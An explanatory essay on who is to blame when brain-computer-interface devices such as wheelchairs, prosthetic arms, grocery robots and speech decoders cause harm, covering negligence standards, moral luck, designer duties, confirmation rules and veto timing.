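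Nina may still be to blame, depending on how the accident happened. The paper gives four possible explanations. The last column of the table adds earlier choices that might change the verdict.

| Explanation | Verdict in the paper | What tracing might add |
|---|---|---|
| Nina saw the bystander but could not correct the chair | Blameless | She was driving fast, though she knew the chair responds slowly |
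| The BCI malfunctioned and took the wrong path | Blameless | It had done the same thing the week before |
| Controlling the chair took all her attention, so she did not notice the bystander | Possibly responsible, and may need more or better training | She chose a busy street before she had practised enough |
| She did not take enough account of the chance of hitting someone | Responsible, and her chair may need software that avoids people | She had ignored several near misses |

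The software makes the chair safer without making Nina more careful. For a bystander, this may be better than lecturing her, since the software's default constraint works even when Nina forgets.

The user of a grocery robot doesn't steer it, so her most likely mistake is underestimating the risk of sending it out. The training Kiel-Chisholm has in mind would help because it includes learning where the device is unreliable.

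Rainey, Maslen and Savulescu propose treating people who depend on a BCI more leniently. They borrow the idea of "reasonable adjustment" from British employment law, which requires employers to give disabled workers, as far as is reasonable, the same access to a job as anyone else. They extend this idea to say that when a disabled person could not do something without a BCI, others should take into account that she is acting in a "non-optimal environment". If she hit someone by mistake with a prosthetic arm, she would still be at fault, but less blameworthy than someone who made the same mistake while wearing the arm for fun. The leniency covers failures of control, not deliberate crimes. They think it could also apply to other assistive technologies, such as devices controlled by blinking.

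Hand's test gives a similar result without a special rule. Suppose that each outing in a brain-controlled wheelchair carries a 1 in 10,000 risk of an injury that counts as a loss of 200,000, so the expected loss is 20. Rick can avoid the risk by walking, and would lose only 5 in fun, so he should walk. Nina can avoid it only by staying at home, and would lose 300, so she may go out. Now suppose that either of them would lose 3 by driving slowly in crowds, which halves the risk and so cuts the expected loss by 10. Nina should drive slowly even though her need justifies using the chair, and so should Rick if he insists on driving.

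The two approaches still differ. Under Hand's test, if Nina drives slowly and hits someone anyway, she has done nothing wrong, whereas under "reasonable adjustment" she may have done something wrong but deserve less blame. Hand's test also counts Rick's enjoyment. If driving the chair were worth 50 to him, he could pass the test without needing the chair. Rainey, Maslen and Savulescu would presumably object, since they compare recreational users to unqualified people who drive cars.

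Other researchers would keep some recreational devices from people like Rick for a different reason, which is that too little is known about how implants affect the human mind. According to heise online's *Brain-Computer Interface*, Philipp Kellmeyer, Christoph Bublitz and others have called for a moratorium on non-medical implants until researchers understand these effects well enough.

### The bystander's side

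A bystander's broken ankle hurts just as much whether Nina or Rick caused it. She might ask why she should receive less consideration because the person who hit her needed the wheelchair.

The law often favours the injured person. Kiel-Chisholm notes that Australian courts hold a learner driver to the same standard of care as any other driver, which makes sense if the standard exists to protect other road users. He applies this standard to a driver with brain-controlled prosthetic legs who fails to give way at a junction and hits another car. On this view, difficulty with the pedals doesn't excuse that driver any more than it would excuse a learner.

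The comparison with employment also favours the bystander. An employer who pays for a ramp can plan for the expense and has a continuing relationship with the worker. The person whom Nina knocks down had no chance to plan and has no such relationship with her. Rainey, Maslen and Savulescu compare Nina to someone with limited mobility who walks slowly in a rushing crowd, but a slow walker usually delays people without injuring them.

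One reply is that the adjustment concerns blame, while the bystander may care mainly about who pays for her treatment. Bublitz and colleagues favour strict liability in civil law, under which a user would have to pay compensation even if she had taken every reasonable precaution. They also suggest reconsidering negligence liability for people who use BCIs to restore lost abilities, drawing on the United Nations Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities. A legal system could in principle compensate the bystander in full without condemning Nina. But if Nina had to pay the compensation herself, she might not feel that the adjustment had helped her much.

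Another reply is that everyone imposes some risk on others. People drive to the cinema when they could walk, and pedestrians put up with the danger. If we accept that risk for the driver's comfort, it would be strange to reject a similar one that allows Nina to leave her house.

Kiel-Chisholm points out that courts already apply different standards of care to children, professionals and people with physical disabilities. They might therefore ask what a reasonable person with the same or a similar BCI would have done in the same circumstances. He considers this uncertain and assumes the ordinary standard for the rest of his analysis. Even the adjusted standard would give bystanders some protection, because a reasonable person who knew that her prosthetic legs respond slowly would brake earlier.

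How much care the user must take depends partly on what training can achieve. Kiel-Chisholm thinks it would be relatively easy and not excessively expensive for a user to learn the device's limitations and how to deal with them. This seems optimistic, given that Rainey, Maslen and Savulescu say that learning to use a BCI reliably takes significant training and mental discipline. Kiel-Chisholm also lists nine things that might have gone wrong at the junction, and only one or two are mistakes by the driver. The others include the decoder missing her signal to brake or taking it as a signal to accelerate. No amount of training would reliably prevent such errors, but training could teach her to leave enough time to repeat the signal.

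### Is "necessary" the right line?

Dasgupta, Versalovic and colleagues also raise objections on behalf of disabled users. In *BCI Mediated Action and Responsibility*, they question the distinction between recreation and necessity. Kiel-Chisholm quotes them as saying that responsibility should depend on factors such as how much control a particular BCI gives, how much training the user has had, and whether she is acting negligently or recklessly.

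The distinction is hard to apply. Nina might take her wheelchair to a nightclub, which most people would call recreation. Rainey, Maslen and Savulescu can still call this necessary use, because they define it by whether she could act in that way without the device, and she couldn't get to the club otherwise. But suppose a paralysed man sends a robot for ham when he could have asked his neighbour. He needed the robot only if the relevant action is getting ham without asking anyone for a favour, rather than simply getting ham. A rule that denied him leniency because he has a helpful neighbour would give very little weight to his independence.

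Hand's test does not require drawing this line. It takes into account how much the user would lose by not using the robot, which can include a loss of independence. The user gets a little leeway if the alternative is mildly annoying and a lot if it is staying in bed. The test can also account for the control and training that Dasgupta and colleagues emphasise, because both affect the probability of harm.

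Leniency could also be condescending. If people expect less of Nina because she is disabled, they may also trust her less, and a shop might refuse to admit her robot on the grounds that nobody would hold her to account for it. Rainey, Maslen and Savulescu deny that their proposal is patronising and say it follows from the limited control such devices give. But limited control can't explain why Nina deserves more leniency than Rick, because his chair is just as hard to control.

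Unlike Nina, Rick has a good alternative. This difference is a better basis for the proposal, and it isn't condescending. It treats Nina as a competent adult who took a risk most people would take in her position, and it would also excuse Rick if he broke both legs and had no other way to get about.

### Starting from blame

Control is difficult to measure, and philosophers disagree about how much of it responsibility requires. *BCI-Mediated Action, Blame, and Responsibility* (Vukov and Rempala, 2020) therefore recommends asking first how much blame would be proportionate, and working out responsibility from that. If an old friend fails to turn up for coffee, it would be too much to end the friendship but odd not to blame him at all. Vukov and Rempala think we can judge how much blame is proportionate more easily than how far someone was in control.

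They say Nina deserves less blame than Rick because she needs the wheelchair. She may also have had training he lacks, since people who receive a BCI for medical reasons would presumably have to train, while a recreational user might just buy one. They compare an untrained Rick to someone at a public computer who doesn't notice that others are waiting. Luck may matter too, and so may Nina's attitude afterwards, since we would blame her more if she were flippant about the accident than if she were sorry.

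Their approach is practical because an onlooker can find out whether Nina attended her training much more easily than how well a decoder matched her intentions. But it is less independent of control than it looks. Training matters to blame largely because it improves control and makes accidents easier to foresee. An hour of training that did neither would hardly affect how much we should blame her.

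Nina's remorse affects how we should treat her after the accident, but it can't change how carefully she drove. Vukov and Rempala partly allow for this, since they say that a greater proportion of blame indicates greater responsibility but may not entail it. To judge how much care Nina owed, we should concentrate on her need and her training.

It also helps to consider need and training separately. Suppose Rick has practised for 200 hours and Nina got her chair yesterday. Her need counts in her favour, but she lacks the skill that counts in his. She might be justified in going to a pharmacy through quiet streets, but a trip through a packed railway station would be hard to justify before she had learned to stop the chair.

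### Three situations in which a user is liable

Bublitz and colleagues argue that a user can be liable in three situations, according to *Understanding the Ethical Issues of Brain-Computer Interfaces (BCIs)* (Livanis, Voultsos and colleagues, 2024). The examples here apply these situations to the grocery robot.

- The user performs a harmful action while using the BCI. She might order the robot to ram a customer.
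- She fails to prevent a harmful effect of using it. She might see on her phone that the robot is heading for the queue and not bother to stop it. Clausen and colleagues similarly compare a user who fails to exercise a veto to a driver who doesn't brake.
- Using the BCI has a harmful outcome that was foreseeable. She might send the robot to a crowded shop although it has been bumping into furniture all week, and then fall asleep.

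INTERFACES reports that users will usually be responsible for a harmful event even if a computer was controlling it, and even if the computer's output came from self-learning algorithms.

However, it can be difficult to prove what happened. Bublitz and colleagues describe an "epistemic gap" where mind and machine meet, because it may be impossible to tell whether the person or the BCI initiated a particular movement. This is a serious problem for a prosecutor trying to show that a user ordered the robot to ram someone, but less so if the accusation is that she sent an erratic robot into a crowd, because most of that evidence is outside her head. Neighbours may have seen the robot hit the furniture, and the designer's records may show whether she completed her training and how often the robot had stopped too late for an obstacle.

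## Is the user to blame when the robot acts on a stray thought or an unfinished plan?

Sam punches Alex in the head during an argument, then says he didn't mean to. Few people would believe him, because people normally have very good control over their arms. We might excuse him if his arm had gone into spasm, or if Alex had crept up beside him while he was stretching. *When Thinking is Doing* compares Sam with Bob, whose robotic arm also punches Alex. Bob says he didn't mean it either, and his excuse is harder to dismiss because he moves the arm by vividly imagining the movement he wants.

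Bob may be lying. He may have wanted to hit Alex and commanded the arm to do it. But an unwanted image, a misread signal or a mechanical fault could also have set off the arm. Bob may only have had a grudge and a vague plan to hit Alex some other day, or he may have deliberately pictured the punch because it was satisfying, without wanting it to happen. Alex gets the same bruise in every case, and the decoder's records might look the same in several of them. Rainey, Maslen and Savulescu add that an arm that responds to a hazy intention isn't necessarily broken, since the signal may have been close enough to a command.

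### Why a decoder may confuse a thought with a command

*Discrimination of Motor Imagery-Induced EEG Patterns* explains that imagining a movement and carrying it out activate overlapping brain networks, and that BCIs depend on this overlap to restore movement to paralysed people. But the overlap also makes it harder to tell whether a user is daydreaming about a movement or commanding the robot to make it.

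Most people can vividly imagine throwing a cup they are holding and easily refrain from doing it, because throwing it takes a further decision and further neural activity to move their muscles. A BCI that responds to the imagining may act before the user has made that decision.

In *Brain-Computer Interface tool use and the Contemplation Conundrum*, Dvija Mehta argues that no known neural marker separates considering a movement from intending it. If a chess player's BCI plays a move he was about to reject, Mehta calls the move voluntary but unintentional, because he was imagining moves on purpose but had not decided on that one.

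A designer might try to solve this by having the decoder respond only to especially vivid imagining, but Mehta argues that vividness varies greatly between people and that nobody has shown it to be a reliable sign of intention. People with aphantasia, who can't form mental pictures at will, might be unable to use such a device.

Trying and imagining do differ in the brain, however. *Neural Representation of Observed, Imagined, and Attempted Grasping Force in Motor Cortex* found that when people with paralysed limbs tried to grip with different degrees of force, their neural patterns were more distinct and easier to decode than when they only imagined gripping. *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* describes a "motor intent" dimension in neural activity, which helps to stop a decoder for attempted speech from voicing silent speech. But neither result shows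 that a decoder can distinguish a plan for tomorrow from a decision to act now. Li and colleagues' simulated arm could grasp using activity recorded before a monkey had moved.

### The thrown glass of water

In *Two Problems of Moral Luck for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Miller uses pairs of cases to examine how much users are to blame for such mistakes. Moral luck is the idea that how much blame someone deserves can depend partly on things outside their control.

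Standard Saul is sitting in a dull faculty meeting. His mind wanders and, without meaning to, he vividly imagines throwing his glass of water in a colleague's face. Nothing happens. BCI-Paul has the same daydream, but he has prosthetic arms that he controls through a BCI. The BCI mistakes the image for a command, and the arms throw the water at the colleague.

Miller thinks neither man is to blame. Paul can't be directly to blame for an image that came into his head involuntarily, so he isn't to blame for its consequences either. The same conclusion follows from the Comparative Control Principle, which is that two people who differ only in ways beyond their control deserve the same amount of blame. Saul is blameless, and Paul differs from him only because of a device's error, so Paul is blameless too.

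Philosophers disagree about this principle. Suppose two people drive equally recklessly down a dark street, and each swerves onto the pavement. The first driver's pavement is empty, but the second driver kills several pedestrians. Many people think the second driver deserves more blame, which would make the principle false. Others keep the principle because it seems unfair to blame a driver more for where other people happened to be walking. Paul is excused whichever side is right, because the image was involuntary.

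Paul could still be at fault for an earlier choice, like a driver who knowingly skips his epilepsy medication and then has a seizure and crashes. For example, he might have picked up a cup of hot coffee next to a colleague after his arms had already thrown two drinks that morning.

Bob's excuse is weaker if he pictured the punch on purpose. His arm responds to imagined movements, so he was doing what makes it move while Alex's head was in reach. That is rather like playing with the trigger of a loaded gun to vent frustration. *Ethical aspects of brain computer interfaces* reports a debate about whether we have less control over our thoughts than over our bodies. The answer seems to depend on the thought, because Bob can't prevent an image from flashing into his mind but can usually stop himself from dwelling on it.

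### The plan on the skyscraper

In Miller's harder case, Typical Terry is on top of a skyscraper with Gary, a business rival he often meets there to make deals. It occurs to Terry that he might one day benefit from getting rid of Gary, so he plans to push him off at some later time if business goes badly. Moments later, his conscience troubles him and he gives up the plan. BCI-Barry forms the same plan and would have given it up just as quickly. But Barry has brain-controlled arms, and his BCI misclassifies the plan as a command to act now, so the arms push Gary to his death.

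Barry can't use Paul's excuse, because he formed his plan voluntarily. He had also learned in training that BCIs can mistake a plan for a command, though he wasn't thinking about this on the roof. Gary's death therefore looks like a foreseeable result of something Barry chose to do, so he seems much more to blame than Terry, even though the device's mistake is the only difference between them.

Someone might reply that we all use things that can go wrong, such as a toaster that starts a fire. Miller answers that we aren't normally to blame for a malfunction unless we were already doing something wrong, such as using the toaster carelessly. Barry was doing something wrong, but other people can make a wicked plan without any risk that their arms will immediately carry it out. Barry also runs the usual risks. If he drives a car, either its steering or his BCI could fail.

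The same problem arises for punishment. In another of Miller's cases, Jerry drives five miles to work in a car that sometimes veers to the right. He can't afford to repair it, there is no public transport, and he can't find a job nearer home. One evening the car veers and kills a pedestrian. Miller thinks Jerry plausibly deserves punishment for involuntary manslaughter. If Jerry said he wasn't thinking about the steering that evening, we would reply that he should have been. Barry also knew of a fault and wasn't thinking about it. So if Jerry deserves punishment, Barry seems to deserve it too, while Terry is left with only a guilty conscience.

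### Why Miller thinks Barry is not to blame

Miller considers four ways to resolve the problem.

| Proposal | Miller's response |
|---|---|
| Barry is to blame, and not just through bad luck, because he could have avoided the death by not forming the plan. | He could have foreseen the death, but it would be unreasonable to expect him to. |
| Barry and Terry both deserve punishment. | Terry took no step towards killing anyone. An assassin who shoots and misses has attempted murder, but Terry only made a plan. |
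| Barry is to blame for the death but doesn't deserve punishment. | If he really were to blame for something so serious, it would be hard to see why he didn't deserve punishment. |
| Barry is not to blame for the death, so he doesn't deserve punishment for it. | Miller accepts this proposal. |

He argues that it is fair to blame someone for an outcome only if we could reasonably expect them to avoid it. We can reasonably expect this only if we can also expect them to realise that the outcome might happen. So it is fair to blame someone only for outcomes that were reasonably foreseeable when they acted.

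Miller then argues that Gary's death was not reasonably foreseeable. Barry could have foreseen it if he had happened to remember his training at the right moment. But he forms plans all day, and any of them might set off his arms. He would have to check every plan, however fleeting, before it could move his arms to be sure of catching the dangerous ones. That would require either extraordinary attention or doing everything very slowly.

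Miller cites a study of eight focus groups, which discussed a BCI for spelling words, as evidence that using a BCI is already tiring. Participants in four groups worried about mental fatigue, and participants in five said that ordinary household noises, such as an ice maker dropping its cubes, could break their concentration. This evidence is indirect, since selecting letters isn't the same as monitoring one's own plans, but someone who finds spelling with a BCI exhausting is unlikely to have much attention left for that monitoring.

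Jerry only has to remember that his car is dangerous when he decides whether to drive it, which is much easier than monitoring his thoughts.

### Could Barry watch only his violent plans?

Barry might not need to check every plan. We could expect him to watch for plans to hurt people and ignore the rest.

Miller replies with two cases in which a harmful plan isn't violent. Carrie has left some undeclared earnings out of her online tax return and is about to submit it when a text message arrives. She decides to reply first and then submit the return, but her BCI takes this plan as a command and her prosthetic hand presses "enter". Without the mistake, she would have felt guilty and changed her mind. Sherry wants to find out how fast her new car can accelerate but feels light-headed, so she decides to wait until after lunch. Her BCI makes her prosthetic leg press the accelerator at once, and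 the car goes well over the speed limit. She too would have changed her mind. Miller argues that there are countless cases like these, so users would have to monitor far more than their violent plans.

This doesn't fully answer the objection. Even if we can't expect Carrie to monitor her plans about tax returns, we might still expect Barry to monitor his plans to kill people, just as we expect more care with kitchen knives than with spoons. If Barry formed 200 plans a day and his BCI wrongly acted on one in 100,000 (both invented numbers), he would have to check 73,000 plans a year to catch, on average, fewer than one mistake, which would probably be harmless. If he made one plan a year to kill somebody, checking it would take a moment and might save a life. In a note, Miller allows for a mixed view, suggested by Gabriel De Marco, on which users could be to blame when the plan was violent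 but not in cases like Carrie's.

A better reason to doubt that Barry could protect Gary by watching his own plans is that he can't notice a plan is violent until he has started to form it, and by then his arms may be moving. *When Thinking is Doing* quotes Walter Glannon, who finds it unclear how a user could change her mind and cancel a movement that a device can already predict from her brain signals. Barry would do better to take precautions earlier, such as moving away from the edge when he notices he is angry with Gary.

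Miller doubts that we could turn such precautions into general rules, because a BCI user might accidentally push someone on a busy street, beside a river or on a cruise ship. Carrie can hardly avoid being near buttons. But we often expect people to take care without giving them a list of dangerous places. For example, we expect someone carrying a ladder on their shoulder to look before turning round, wherever they are.

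A rule about violent plans would also miss some of the most dangerous plans. For example, a cook with brain-controlled arms might be holding a pan of boiling water and planning to empty it into the sink once her daughter has moved out of the way. Her plan is innocent, but her daughter could be badly burned if the arms carried it out immediately. This supports Miller's view that users would have a lot to watch for.

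Barry had no good reason to plan a murder and is to blame for the plan, so he may seem to deserve less sympathy than the cook. But someone who does wrong isn't necessarily to blame for everything that follows. If a thief steals a parcel that turns out to contain medicine, and its owner dies without it, the thief is to blame for the theft, but not for the death unless he should have expected something like it.

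Whether Barry is to blame for Gary's death therefore depends on how much warning he had. Miller's conclusion seems right if Barry's training mentioned the fault as a remote possibility and his arms had worked perfectly for years. It seems wrong if the arms had acted on his plans twice that month. Barry would then have had as much reason as Jerry to be careful, yet he went up to a roof with a man he might want to push off it.

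Blame also depends on whether the user has time to stop the robot. Barry's arms moved before he had time for moral second thoughts, but a grocery robot that leaves because its user was thinking about tomorrow's ham may take half an hour to reach the shop, so she could have time to notice and recall it.

### If the user wears the device for fun

Miller accepts that we can expect more of someone who uses a BCI for recreation. It may be reasonable to ask such a person to be extraordinarily careful for an hour, but not to ask a disabled person to be that careful all day, every day. If Barry had been wearing brain-controlled arms as a hobby, he could have taken them off before meeting Gary, and he might well be to blame for the death.

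But this brings back the problem of moral luck. Another hobbyist could form the same plan on the same roof, just as carelessly, and get away with it because his device happened to work. The two hobbyists would be like the two reckless drivers, and we would have to decide whether the one whose device failed deserves more blame. Miller's solution spares people who depend on BCIs a kind of bad luck that other people don't face, but it doesn't settle that question.

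### What Barry owes if he is not to blame

Even if Barry isn't to blame for Gary's death, it would be disturbing if he just shrugged it off. Miller suggests Barry should feel what the philosopher Bernard Williams called agent-regret. Anyone who hears about the death can regret it, but only someone who helped bring it about can feel agent-regret. Williams's example is a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. People rightly try to comfort him, but they would have doubts about a driver who was comforted too easily. Marcia Baron, another philosopher, adds that the driver's pain is partly about having been the one who did it.

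The comparison with the lorry driver suits Paul better than Barry, even though Paul only got someone wet. The driver did nothing wrong, whereas Barry planned a murder. Barry should feel guilty about the plan, as Terry should, and he should also feel agent-regret about the death.

Other people may also treat Barry differently. T. M. Scanlon thinks blaming someone involves changing one's relationship with them, for instance by trusting them less. In his view, bad luck doesn't make a person more blameworthy, but it can make their fault matter more to the people it affects. Gary's family might not believe Barry is a worse man than Terry, but they might still eventually forgive Terry for a passing thought and never want to be in the same room as Barry.

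It is less clear whether Barry should apologise. He can apologise for planning to kill Gary, but Terry could do that too. Apologising for the death itself seems odd if Barry wasn't at fault for it. Some philosophers think people can apologise without being blameworthy. Derk Pereboom thinks a person can use an apology to acknowledge a wrong, express the wish not to have done it and promise to avoid it in future. Bruce Waller thinks a person can use one to acknowledge a flaw in their character. Miller doubts that either account covers Gary's death, since the movement of Barry's arms was not something Barry did, and an accident doesn't obviously express a flaw in him. Miller thinks Barry could still say how deeply he regrets that his own agency played a part in the death.

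Pereboom's promise would have a practical side, because Barry now knows what his arms can do. If he went back to holding meetings on rooftops without having the decoder checked, a second death would be reasonably foreseeable.

### Words that were meant to stay private

A speech interface can turn covert speech, words the user clearly imagines saying without making a sound, into a synthetic voice. If a private thought resembles covert speech closely enough, the device might say it aloud. In *Control and Ownership of Neuroprosthetic Speech*, Hannah Maslen and Stephen Rainey distinguish the user's control over producing such words from her ownership of what they say. How much control she had and what she could foresee both affect whether she is responsible for the words. On their account, she owns what the words say if, knowing that the device may have influenced them, she would on reflection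 endorse them as fitting her values, desires and beliefs, or could give some other reason for endorsing them.

An interface can reproduce a thought word for word even if the user doesn't own it, such as an intrusive thought she finds repellent. She can also own words she didn't choose. If the device's language model finishes her sentence better than she would have, she may gladly accept the result, as people sometimes do when a friend takes the words out of their mouth.

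Suppose a woman's speech interface says at a dinner party that the soup is revolting. She doesn't think so. Either the phrase crossed her mind or the language model predicted the wrong word. If she knew that the device sometimes did this but left it on, Maslen and Rainey would say that she can be to blame for producing the remark without being to blame for its content. She should apologise to her host, but he would be wrong to conclude that she dislikes the soup.

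The case is harder if she does find the soup revolting and was politely keeping quiet. The content seems to be hers, because she believes it. But she never wanted to say it, and if she had no reason to expect the leak, she isn't to blame for saying it. "Endorsing" the words could mean agreeing with them or wanting other people to hear them, and tactful people often agree with words they don't want others to hear.

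Mistakes in speech can also be harder to recognise than mistakes in movement. Barry knows at once that he didn't mean to push Gary then, but Maslen and Rainey point out that people often start speaking with only a "hazy" intention, such as to disagree with someone, and find the words as they go. If the device supplies some of the words, the user may be unsure whether they are what she meant, and hearing them in her own synthetic voice may persuade her that they are. Someone using predictive text can at least read the message before sending it.

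*Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* reports a test of decoding silent speech in three people who had severe difficulty speaking. Using inner speech took less effort and was more comfortable than trying to speak aloud, so some users may prefer it even if it carries a greater risk of leaking thoughts they didn't mean to express. To reduce that risk, the researchers had users unlock the decoder with a keyword. If a stray thought leaks, a user who unlocked the decoder and then let her mind wander during a conversation has less of an excuse than one whose device was supposed to be locked.

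*Brain Computer Interfaces and Communication Disabilities* suggests another check, in which the user performs a separate mental task after each utterance to endorse or reject it. This could work well for a witness in court, where a judge can disregard a statement that the witness rejects. At the dinner party, the rejection would come too late, because the host would already have heard what the user thinks of the soup.

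## What is the designer responsible for?

Barry's arms pushed Gary off the roof because his plan looked enough like a command to set them moving. The designers, not Barry, decided how close the resemblance had to be. Designers make many decisions like this before a user gives her first command, and she may never hear about most of them.

### What the designer decides in advance

| Decision | What depends on it | How it could lead to an injury |
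|---|---|---|
| The decoder's priors | Which goal the system expects before it reads a signal | A user who nearly always asks for the kettle gets boiling water when she wants her phone |
| The certainty required before acting | How readily an unclear signal moves the robot | A passing thought sets off an arm |
| The default constraints | What the robot avoids without being told | The robot treats a queue as something to drive through |
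| Training | What the user learns about the robot's weak points | She practises in an empty room and first meets a crowd at the shop |
| Warnings | Which risks she can weigh up | The leaflet advises "care in busy places" but omits that the robot brakes late |
| Logs | What an investigator can find out afterwards | Nobody identifies the fault, so it happens again |

These decisions can conflict. Wolkenstein, Jox and Friedrich (2018), in *Brain–Computer Interfaces*, describe a trade-off between speed and accuracy, because a decoder that takes longer classifies signals better. A sensible designer would make the robot wait for strong evidence before it starts an errand but require much less before it stops, since a needless stop usually wastes a few seconds and a late one can leave somebody with a broken leg.

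The designer should give similar thought to logs. If a log contains only the winning goal, an investigator will learn only that the software chose the kettle. If it also contains the probability of every other goal, she may find that the kettle was only slightly more likely than the phone, at 41 percent to 39. She would also want to know which version of the software was running, what the cameras detected, whether the robot asked for confirmation and whether the user tried to stop it. Such a log could reveal a good deal about the user's mind, so the designer also has to decide how long to keep it and who may read it.

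The designer's work may continue long after the sale. Bergeron, Iorio-Morin and colleagues (2023) report in *Use of Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces in Pediatric Neurosurgery* that calibrating an implant's decoder takes weeks of intensive training and constant oversight by engineers, partly because the electrodes shift by fractions of a millimetre. The robotic arm that worked for seven months without adjustment suggests that newer decoders may need less attention. But if an engineer recalibrates a decoder and the next day it confuses "stop" with "go", the designer can hardly claim to have had no control over the robot since the sale.

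### Why designers must expect incomplete goals

Users can't list every limit on an errand. The designer doesn't know which limit a particular user will forget, but can be almost certain that many users will leave out the obvious ones.

The designer also sees far more errands than any user. Suppose 10,000 robots each run one errand a day, and on one errand in 10,000 a queue blocks the only route to the counter. A single user would meet this situation about once in 27 years, so we might forgive her for never having thought of it. One of the designer's robots would meet it about once a day. The designer can also deal with it once, in the software, so that users don't have to remember it on every errand.

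The designer should build in default constraints against the ordinary dangers of any place where they expect people to use the robot. If the designer in Rainey's example sold the robot for shopping without making it avoid customers, that was a serious failure, even if the user should also have thought of the danger.

This argument has limits, because the designer can't foresee that a guest has a nut allergy or that children are racing carts beside the shop. The designer can only give the user a way to tell the robot about such things.

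A designer who foresees a misuse isn't automatically responsible for it. A company that makes kitchen knives can be sure that somebody will stab someone with one, but it can't prevent this without making the knives useless for cutting food. The designer of a grocery robot has less excuse, because a robot that refused to ram people could still buy groceries.

Sometimes no known software deals with the danger well enough. We can't blame a designer for failing to install something that doesn't exist, but we can ask why the designer sold the robot for use in crowds. The designer could have restricted it to quiet hours, or to shops where staff bring the goods to the door. But these restrictions would mainly burden people who can't go to the shop themselves.

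A learning system's unpredictability does little to excuse its designer, just as the tiger's unpredictability did little to excuse the zoo manager in Gless and colleagues' example. A designer who doesn't know what a robot will do in a crowd should know not to send it into one. *Closed-Loop Neurotechnologies, Agency and Mental Interference* (Tesink, Douglas and colleagues, 2026), which is mainly about devices that stimulate the brain, discusses a claim by Kellmeyer and others that some neurotechnologies are complex enough to count as moral agents, because even their engineers can't predict their behaviour. Tesink and colleagues treat this claim as contested, and even if it were accepted, it would do little to excuse the designer.

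The argument is more complicated if one firm makes the interface and another makes the robot. The robot's maker may assume a person is watching and will stop the robot in time, while the interface's maker assumes the robot avoids people by itself. Each assumption may be reasonable alone, but if the firms advertise their products as working together, they can foresee that people will combine them, and at least one of the firms has to test the combination.

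### When should the robot ask?

A designer can reduce the harm from misread goals by having the robot ask for confirmation. Asking takes time and effort, so it isn't always worth it.

Let *p* be the probability that the system has the right goal, *H* the harm if it acts on the wrong one, and *c* the cost of asking, all measured on the same scale. A robot that doesn't ask causes an expected harm of (1 − *p*) × *H*. If the user always catches a mistake when the robot asks, the question prevents that harm at a cost of *c*. So the robot should ask when

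(1 − *p*) × *H* > *c*

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the system is 97 percent certain and the inconvenience of asking counts as a harm of 1. If a mistake would do harm of 1,000, such as scalding a visitor, the expected harm is 0.03 × 1,000 = 30, so the robot should ask. If a mistake would do harm of 5, such as bringing tea instead of coffee, the expected harm is 0.15, so the robot should act without asking. The expected harm equals the inconvenience of asking when a mistake would do harm of about 33.

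Under the same rule, a robot needs a certainty of 1 − *c*/*H* before it may act without asking, which is 99.9 percent for the scalding and 80 percent for the tea. If a designer sets one threshold for every command, the robot will act too readily when a mistake could scald someone or ask too often about tea.

*H* depends on what the robot is about to do. If the system calculates a 97 percent probability that the user wants her phone, it can bring the phone, because a mistake would hurt nobody. At the same probability for the kettle, it should ask her first, because a mistake could hurt someone. The designer also needs the probability for this particular command, since a decoder can be accurate overall but less reliable for some commands.

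A user who is asked to confirm every command learns to say yes without reading the question, because it is usually correct. Suppose she gives 99 harmless commands a day and one dangerous one, with the numbers above. If the robot asks only about the dangerous command, it prevents an expected harm of 30 and adds a burden of 1, a net gain of 29. If it asks about all 100 and she becomes so bored that she catches only half of the mistakes, it prevents an expected harm of 15 from the dangerous command and about 7 from the others but adds a burden of 100, so she would be better off with a robot that never asked.

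The rule adds up inconvenience and harm that may fall on different people. The user has to answer the robot's questions, but a mistake may scald a stranger. A designer that listens only to its customers' complaints will therefore tend to make the robot ask too rarely.

### What a confirmation doesn't catch

Asking for confirmation would not have protected the customers in Rainey's story. The robot would have asked "Get ham?", the user would have said yes, and the robot would have driven through the queue. The question tests whether the system has read the goal correctly, and it had. Even if *p* were 1, so that the rule never required the robot to ask, the goal would still be incomplete.

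To catch an incomplete goal, the robot has to ask the user about its plan. This is useful when the software detects a problem but can't determine what the user would prefer. For example, the robot might report that the shop is crowded and ask whether to wait or come home. Asking makes less sense when the plan would knock down 40 people. If the software can recognise that outcome, the designer should have it reject the plan, and if it can't, nothing will prompt the robot to ask.

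### Can the user stop it in time?

Wolkenstein and colleagues think BCI users should have a right to veto what the device does, for instance through an emergency stop. They argue that a BCI is part of the user's action and connects directly with the brain processes that start it, whereas a bank can decide about a loan without its credit-scoring algorithm. A simpler argument is that decoders make mistakes, and a user who is watching will often be the first to notice.

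Glannon doubted that a user could change her mind in time. *The point of no return in vetoing self-initiated movements* (Schultze-Kraft, Birman and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment on how late people can cancel a movement. Participants tried to press a button while a BCI monitored them for the brain activity that comes before a voluntary movement and gave a stop signal when it detected that activity. They could still cancel if the signal came more than about 200 milliseconds before the movement began.

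So people can change their minds after a machine has detected that they are about to move. But these participants were holding back their own muscles before any movement began. If a robot acts on the early brain activity, the person may change their mind too late to stop it, and Glannon's doubt remains. The designer can help by making the robot wait briefly before acting on a command. A half-second delay might have saved Gary, though it would make catching a ball very hard. A grocery robot could wait a minute before leaving the house, and few users would mind.

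A robot that is already moving is harder to stop. Suppose it travels at 1.5 metres a second, the user takes half a second to notice a danger, and her BCI takes another second to pass on the command. The robot covers 2.25 metres before it begins to brake. Her veto would come too late to protect a customer standing a metre in front of it, so the robot needs to be able to stop by itself.

A veto that goes through the same decoder as the other commands will fail when the decoder does. A separate channel is better, such as a switch, a jaw movement or a carer with a button, provided the particular user can operate it.

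The largest difficulty is that somebody has to watch the robot. Spelling with a BCI already tires people, according to the focus groups that Miller cites, and watching for a mistake that happens once in a thousand trips would be tiring and dull. If the user has to watch the whole errand, she might see little point in delegating it. A designer should expect a safeguard that relies on her constant attention to fail. It would be better for the robot to alert her when it reaches the shop or finds something unusual.

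### Using the brain's reaction to mistakes

When people see a machine do the wrong thing, their EEG often shows a characteristic response, called an error-related potential, within about half a second. The user doesn't have to produce it deliberately, so it could stop a robot without adding to her work.

Ferrez and Millán (2008), in *Error-related EEG potentials generated during simulated brain–computer interaction*, tested this with five healthy volunteers. Their program recognised 79.2 percent of the volunteers' EEG responses to the interface's errors and 83.5 percent of those to its correct actions.

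These figures are less useful than they sound when errors are rare. Suppose a robot carries out 1,000 commands and misreads 30. At those rates, the program would catch about 24 of the 30 mistakes. It would also raise false alarms on about 160 of the 970 correct actions, so only 13 percent of its alarms would be genuine.

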